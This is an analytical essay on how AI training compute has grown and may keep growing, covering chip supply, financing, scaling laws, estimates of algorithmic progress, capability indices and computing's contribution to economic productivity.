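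At any given time, most of a developer's chips are not training its next model. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments and less for final training runs and inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of media reports. In 2025, it split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. A developer can therefore enlarge a training run without new chips by reassigning existing ones from experiments or from serving customers.

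Assigning chips to training has become more expensive. Developers can't use those chips to serve paying customers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. By May 2026, the price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, even though the chips were a few months older.

Reinforcement learning has made the boundary between training and inference less clear. A model generates many attempts at a problem, and the training program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers have relied heavily on this method for reasoning models, introduced by OpenAI in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Generating the attempts is the same work as answering users, and memory bandwidth limits both, so chips tend to reach lower utilisation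 than in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Because Epoch AI left fine-tuned models out of its decomposition, its growth rates mostly describe pre-training.

### The training compute of 2026 models

The growth trend is less certain for the newest models. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025 because their developers no longer publish enough to estimate the compute. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI could identify was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a year earlier and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend of 5-fold growth per year had continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27.

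The identity lets us check whether such a run was possible. Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its chips at the end of 2025, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and run them for six months at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak. They would have performed about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, nearly four times as many as were used to train Grok 4. So the hardware needed to keep up with the trend existed, or very nearly did. It is not publicly known whether any developer used it for a single model.

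### How long training runs can get

A third of past growth came from longer training, and this source will probably run out first. A developer that starts a run later can use better chips and better algorithms, so beyond a certain run length it gains more by waiting than by starting early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and puts the limit at 14 to 15 months.

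The simplest version takes a few lines. A developer has to finish a model T years from now and starts the run after waiting s years. Chips and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate g, so each day of training is worth e^(gs) times as much as it would be today, and the run lasts T − s years. The total, e^(gs) × (T − s), is largest when

**T − s = 1/g**

Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold. This gives g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithms account for most of g, so if chips stopped improving, the best length would rise only to about 11 months.

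The length of training runs for the five largest language models at any given time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster than before.

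The argument assumes that a developer has to settle on its methods before a training run starts. If engineers can add improvements during a run, they lose less by starting early, and longer runs make sense. Epoch AI already thinks developers can do this with hardware, by adding newly bought chips partway through.

Gains from utilisation are also limited. Utilisation usually ranges from 20 to 70 per cent, so a developer could gain at most a factor of 3.5 by moving from the bottom of that range to the top.

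### How much developers can spend

The number of AI chips can keep rising only if buyers keep funding them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that hyperscalers' capital spending on AI was expected to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, including money for future data centre leases and power contracts. Epoch AI estimated that the total, including other buyers, would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That is almost 1 per cent of world output and about 3 per cent of US GDP.

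According to a June 2026 projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the largest buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Further growth at the same pace would then require debt, new investors or faster revenue growth.

Revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its compute bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

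Lenders have also been willing to pay for compute in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and is repaid last. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent interest on it, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion.

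Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but Broadcom guaranteed 87 per cent of the chip debt, so lenders were relying more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion, and it isn't clear how many guarantees of that size a supplier can give.

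The leading AI companies' growth in compute is harder to sustain over a longer period, because it has come partly from taking a larger share of the world's stock. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4-fold a year, faster than that stock. Anthropic has also increased its share, for instance by agreeing to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The two companies had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

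After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, sustaining 4-fold annual growth would require 2.7 times as much spending each year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

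### Wafers, memory, packaging and power

Manufacturing capacity limits how quickly spending on chips can add computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three scarce inputs: wafers from TSMC's 3 to 5 nm nodes, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins processor dies and memory on one base. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. The jump in memory prices is the clearest sign of strain in 2026. But Google and Broadcom still increased TPU shipments by 65 per cent in one quarter, so supply can grow, at least for a customer that reserved capacity early.

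If wafers are the bottleneck, better chips add to the world's computing power only if they deliver more performance per square millimetre. A GB300 GPU has about twice as much silicon as an H100, so each wafer yields about half as many GB300s as H100s. Doubling a chip's performance by doubling its area would therefore add nothing to the total. Higher transistor density is one way to get more performance from the same area, so it could matter more in the next few years than its small share of past growth suggests.

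Electricity is the other physical limit. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The size of individual sites matters as well as the total, because a training run works best when its chips are close together and can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size sooner, the doubling time from now until then would be about 11 months.

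Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. Sites with a large power connection are hard to find, and Anthropic's programme gets its 1.43 gigawatts from five sites, the largest with 430 megawatts. Splitting the work this way lets several developers build at once. However, a training run using all five sites would have to move data over long distances, which is possible but harder than training at one site.

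Epoch AI has argued that delays like these will slow the growth of computing power, because each tenfold increase in a developer's investment runs into a slower kind of construction:

| One developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
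| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase, so investors who want to see returns before committing to the next step have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI therefore moved its projected date for a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It added that training runs could keep growing 5-fold for another year or two, since developers could give them a larger share of their chips.

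The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's budget by 2026. When Epoch AI made the forecast, the company's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It later planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Some projects have also been built much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would pass $300 billion a year in 2028, and most of the chips would have to come from factories that manufacturers have already started to build.

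## How computing power and algorithms produce capability

Developers have been multiplying training compute by four or five each year. In the fields where researchers have measured the return, each tenfold increase in compute has come with about the same fixed gain in performance, rather than a tenfold improvement. But algorithms also improved over the same years, and the data do not cleanly separate their contribution from that of compute.

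### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. Their chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. The data come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs after that, when programs had become too strong for human opponents. For weather, they compared the errors in US government temperature forecasts with the capacity of the government's computers. For protein folding, where programs predict the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, they reviewed about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five models.

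In each field they fitted a straight line:

**performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)**

The slope b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
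| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Computing power explains about three quarters of the variation in the accuracy of weather forecasts six or seven days ahead. In chess, where computing power is measured in positions examined per second, a computer's predicted rating is 1,078 plus 242 times the base-10 logarithm of that number. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, which gives a predicted rating of about 3,090. The highest rating a human player has reached is 2,882.

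The oil result needs the most caution. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because they did not trust its figures, leaving only BP. They estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power raises BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, while the exhaustion of easy sites lowers it by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. Taken literally, the estimates imply that computing added about 230 points over that period and exhaustion removed about 290, although a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A modest error in either estimate would change the other a great deal.

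### Why exponential growth in compute gave steady gains

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10⁴, or 10,000, positions, and six turns ahead means a million. Each further turn takes ten times as much computing. If each further turn also adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Real programs skip unpromising moves, so each further turn multiplies the computing required by less than ten.

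Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving each box's length, width and height produces eight times as many boxes, so a tenfold increase in computing allows boxes only 2.2 times smaller in each direction (the cube root of 10).

Because computing power grew exponentially, its logarithm rose by about the same amount every year, and performance also improved at a roughly constant rate. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 tenfold steps on a logarithmic scale. At 242 Elo points per step, that works out to 34 points a year, compared with an actual average of 37.6. For three-day temperature forecasts, computing power grew by 0.18 steps a year. At 0.33 °F per step, that would reduce the error by 0.06 °F a year. The actual error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, which is also 0.06 °F a year.

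How quickly returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thompson and colleagues calculate elasticities of 0.02 to 0.11 across the five fields. The figure for chess is 0.05, so ten times the compute raises a program's Elo rating by about 12 per cent. But the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. Ten times the compute adds about 242 rating points, and a player with that lead over an opponent can expect to win about 80 per cent of the game points, which is odds of four to one. Measured by those odds, the elasticity is 0.6.

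### Testing the causal reading

Thompson and colleagues attribute to compute all the variation that correlates with it, which in chess leaves 12 per cent for other factors such as algorithms. That division would be right only if algorithms had improved independently of compute. Both improved year after year, so the regression attributes any steady algorithmic gain to compute. The calculation for chess and weather above would work out just as well if better algorithms had caused much of the improvement.

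There is good evidence that they did in chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI cite a 2013 survey by Grace of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. She put the gains from algorithms at 50 to 100 per cent of those from hardware, which would make them a third to a half of all progress. Grace considered her estimates optimistic because people tend to measure fields that are advancing fast, but even half of her lower figure exceeds 12 per cent.

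The case for causation rests mainly on experiments by practitioners. The US weather agency can test what a computer twice as fast would achieve by letting a calculation run for two hours when it normally has to finish in one. The algorithm stays the same, so any improvement in the forecast comes from the extra compute. Thompson and colleagues add that oil companies and weather services have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. Both arguments show that compute helps, but they don't confirm the slopes in the table.

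A stricter statistical test uses changes instead of levels. It checks whether performance rose more than usual when computing power did, which removes any steady trend the two share. In chess, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power explains only 3 per cent of the variation. In Go the gain falls slightly, to 209 points, and for BP it halves. For weather, the effect on three-day forecasts shrinks by a third, and the effects on longer forecasts can no longer be distinguished from zero. The test may understate the effect of computing power, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers may need years to exploit new hardware. Still, it suggests that the original slopes for chess and oil are too high.

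The most direct check comes from protein folding, where the Rosetta@home project ran the same method with increasing amounts of compute. The regression results show a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in compute, far below the 6.7 points found across different models. In the accompanying text, the gain is 3 to 8 per cent, which does not match the coefficients. If the coefficients are right, most of the historical gain in protein folding came from better methods, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, that also used more compute.

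### The scaling law for language models

With language models, researchers can train a series of models by the same method and vary only the compute. The loss then follows a power law:

**loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the results. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict every next word. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an E of 1.9 and finds α = 0.093 for small models. It cites an α of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and divided text into tokens differently.

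Suppose a model's loss is 2.9, of which 1.9 is irreducible (E). The table shows how the total loss falls with more compute under each of the two exponents, with E the same for both.

| Training compute | Loss with α = 0.093 | Loss with α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10× | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| 100× | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| 1,000× | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Halving the reducible part takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the lower exponent (2^(1/0.093)) and 90 times as much with the higher one. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, those increases would take 4.6 and 2.8 years respectively.

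### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is a logarithmic measure, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A drop in loss from 2.90 to 2.71, achieved with ten times the compute, raises that probability from typically 5.5 to 6.7 per cent. The improvement compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the correct text a probability about 240 million times as high as the weaker one does.

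Errors compound over long tasks in a similar way. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with errors independent of each other, has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete with even odds, although accuracy per step rises by only half a percentage point. The average loss also gives every token equal weight. Most tokens are easy to predict, so an improvement on the few that decide whether a proof or a program is correct may barely change the average.

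Test scores also respond unevenly to added compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model scoring 10 per cent would then score 20, one scoring 50 per cent would score 69 and one scoring 90 per cent would score 95. The same increase in compute therefore produces a much larger gain on a test of middling difficulty than on an easy one.

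Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much of models' performance is due to compute. Across all the models they studied, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in test scores, because models of similar size differ widely in quality. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. For the best models, however, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

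Starting from Llama 2 inflates compute's 81 per cent share of the doublings in effective compute, because OpenAI's GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was already the better model. At 5-fold a year, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Combined with the same factor of 7.5, that growth would account for 56 per cent of the doublings.

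### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown made the first widely used measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. If efficiency had doubled every two years, the gain over those seven years would have been 11-fold.

Later studies covered many models at once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares two of them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that it halved every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

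Studies of this kind need a measure of performance that remains usable for years, and most tests do not, because models soon score near 100 per cent on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale by assuming that

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model has a single number for capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values that best fit all 1,324 scores. These values make it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

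Ho and colleagues assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k as 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, since the models in each family share one training method and differ only in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

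That result depends heavily on k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. k is 0.20 for Llama 2, which implies 4-fold progress a year, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which implies 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. A dozen models from one company are weak evidence for a rate that is supposed to describe the whole industry.

Some estimates are far higher because they measure how fast followers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line for each of a series of capability levels, using the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median fall in compute is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

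A developer that is catching up has advantages that the leader lacks. It can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method known as distillation, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Newer models also do more reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Catch-up rates therefore measure how soon a given capability can be reached with less training compute, and they overstate how fast algorithms improve the best models.

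For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, together they would have cut compute by a factor of 44, but the combined reduction was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The gains therefore overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

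| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, from 2012 | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Language model performance | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Easy tests, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
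| Mertens and colleagues, 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.4× | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Capability level, followers only | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. About 3-fold is a reasonable central figure for training a model to a fixed level, but 2-fold or 10-fold is hard to rule out with these data. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

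### The falling price of a fixed score

Another approach starts from what users pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run whole tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, because a model with half the price per token still costs twice as much to run if it uses four times as many tokens.

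The price of the cheapest model that achieved a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall came from competition, as developers cut their profit margins. To exclude that effect, the study looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so their prices stay close to the cost of the hardware. Dividing the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices left about 3-fold a year, which the study attributed to better algorithms.

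Hardware made a small contribution to the fall in price. Epoch AI's long-run estimate is that hardware price-performance improves by 30 to 35 per cent a year. At that rate, it accounts for only 11 to 19 per cent of a total price fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms account for about half to two thirds, and competition for most of the rest.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with two others. A 3-fold fall in price each year is a halving every 7½ months. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8 months, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had guessed at a 4-fold improvement a year, which is a halving every 6 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price figure concerns the cost of running a finished model, Epoch AI's figure concerns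 training, and Amodei's is an executive's guess.

*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running frontier models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year as models grew larger and reasoned for longer, even though any fixed level of performance got cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test, so a buyer with a fixed budget would have seen scores improve about half as fast.

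### Algorithms that need compute to pay off

All the rates above treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing the components of a modern language model one at a time with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold progress between 2012 and 2023.

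The difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. They found that the transformer's loss follows a power law with a steeper exponent, so its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the model sizes of 2017, and by a factor of 352 for a typical notable model of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10²² operations.

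A second gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Developers had been increasing model size faster than data until Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two should grow equally. This change gave a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. All the improvements together come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give.

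This makes the rate of progress depend on which algorithm is used for comparison. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient variant, called a mixture of experts, nothing new is invented from one model to the next. Their advantage over LSTMs still grows by 63 per cent a year, because each model is bigger than the last. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

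In the decoupling formula, some growth that researchers had attributed to "other sources" then belongs to the elasticity of compute. If training compute had stopped growing in 2017, developers would still have had the transformer, but they could not have gotten most of its benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with an extreme model, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them.

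That paper presents the usual assumption of a multiplier independent of scale as conclusively refuted, which goes too far. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change that factor considerably, although the two scale-dependent improvements still supply most of the gain if the difference in exponents is a quarter larger or smaller. The researchers also had little earlier work to guide them in tuning large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

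Patel and Han reach a compatible view for a different reason. They think better training methods mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and experiments with small models cannot detect this. Their own finding about data may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity and gains from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality.

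Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. An improvement that grows with scale may show no benefit in a small trial, so developers have to use a lot of compute to find out which ideas are worth keeping. It is hard to say how much faster progress would be with more chips, because the number of researchers rose at the same time as compute, and no one has observed a period when only one of them grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth at AI companies of about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release.

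### Capability indices beside training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale that Epoch AI keeps up to date. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 on the index and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the 50% time horizon. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

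Over those 29 months the index rose by 24 points and the horizon lengthened 61-fold. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, it rose 49-fold over the same period. The horizon has therefore grown about as fast as compute, while the index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The two measures agree fairly well. When Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability score, the fit explained 85 per cent of the variation.

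Algorithms were improving while compute grew, so an elasticity below 1 plus a contribution from algorithms fits the data as well as a horizon that doubles whenever compute doubles. Combining Ho and colleagues' k with their formula for the horizon gives an elasticity of 0.62, or 0.44 to 0.74 across the three Llama families. Over that range, a 49-fold increase in compute would have lengthened the horizon 6- to 18-fold, with algorithms and everything else accounting for the rest. On the same figures, compute accounts for between a third and 55 per cent of the yearly rise in capability.

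Ho and colleagues found that frontier AI capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Their method is prone to false alarms, and on average it reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none. But METR's time horizons point to a similar change, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

Growth in training compute did not speed up in 2024, so something else must have made capability grow faster. The likely cause is reasoning models, since every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which a comparison with training compute leaves out. Capability partly decoupled from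 training compute because developers had found another way to use compute to improve it.

A single capability number also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding test than their overall score predicts and worse on one that uses images. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and few resemble ordinary paid work.

The comparison is even harder for 2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a score of 167, so the index has risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-5. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Capability has clearly kept rising, but without published figures on training compute, outsiders can no longer calculate how much of the rise came from larger training runs.

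## From computing power to economic output

For decades, economists have studied how computing power affects economic output, mostly with data on computers in general because AI is too recent to have left much of a record. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year for his work on growth, wrote in a New York Times book review that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Transistor density had been growing by about 26 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but US productivity had grown more slowly over those years than in the 1950s and 1960s, when few firms owned a computer. Economists call this contrast Solow's paradox.

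### Productivity growth beside density growth

The table uses two measures of productivity, labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Unlike TFP, it also rises when workers get more equipment.

| Period | Density growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s to mid-1990s | 26% (nominal) | about 1.5% | about 0.5% |
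| Mid-1990s to 2004 | 41% (nominal) | 2.85% | 1–2% |
| 2005 to 2019 | 27–29% | 1.3–1.5% | about 0.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | about 13% | 2.2% | 0.8% in 2025 |

*Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown* (Azar, 2022) is the source of the labour productivity rate for 1995–2004, and gives a rate of 1.27 per cent for 2005–2015. Labour productivity grew 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 2.2 per cent a year since, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The TFP rates before 2025 are round numbers because estimates differ by several tenths of a percentage point.

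Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, just as new process nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three. It slowed again in the mid-2000s, when growth in processor performance fell from 52 to 23 per cent a year. The fall in density growth at that point, from 41 to 27 per cent, mostly reflects the switch from nominal figures to real chips rather than an actual slowdown. After 2019, density growth and productivity growth moved in opposite directions.

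American labour productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s from 2.85 to 1.27 per cent a year. At the earlier rate, an hour of work would have produced 17 per cent more after ten years. Azar cites a 2017 study by Syverson in which labour productivity growth across a group of OECD countries also fell, from 2.3 to 1.1 per cent a year, so a purely American explanation is unlikely to be enough.

### Growth accounting

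Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its inputs:

**output growth = labour's income share × growth of labour + capital's income share × growth of capital + TFP growth**

Economists can split capital further, into computing and everything else. Suppose computing earns 4 per cent of national income and the amount of computing that firms use, adjusted for quality, grows by 20 per cent a year. Computing then adds 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percentage points to annual economic growth.

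The income share here serves as the elasticity in the decoupling formula. In a competitive market, a firm buys computers until the last one adds only as much value as it costs, so computing's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when computing rises by one per cent. An elasticity as low as 0.04 explains much of Solow's paradox. If the share in the 1980s was only 1 per cent, growth of 20 per cent a year in computing would have added 0.2 points to annual output growth, which is hard to detect in data that can swing by several points from one year to the next.

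Information technology (IT) also adds to growth through the industries that produce it. If computer and chip makers account for 2 per cent of output and their TFP grows by 20 per cent a year, they add 0.4 percentage points to national TFP growth even if no other industry improves.

According to *Moore's Law and Economic Growth* (Azar, 2021), the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson calculated that IT accounted for 68 per cent of US TFP growth in 1973–1989, 88 per cent in 1989–1995 and about 66 per cent in 1995–2002. IT's share fell after 1995 as other industries began to improve too, but total TFP growth rose. With the round TFP figures in the table, IT's contribution would have more than doubled, from 0.44 points (88 per cent of 0.5) to about 1.0 (66 per cent of 1.5).

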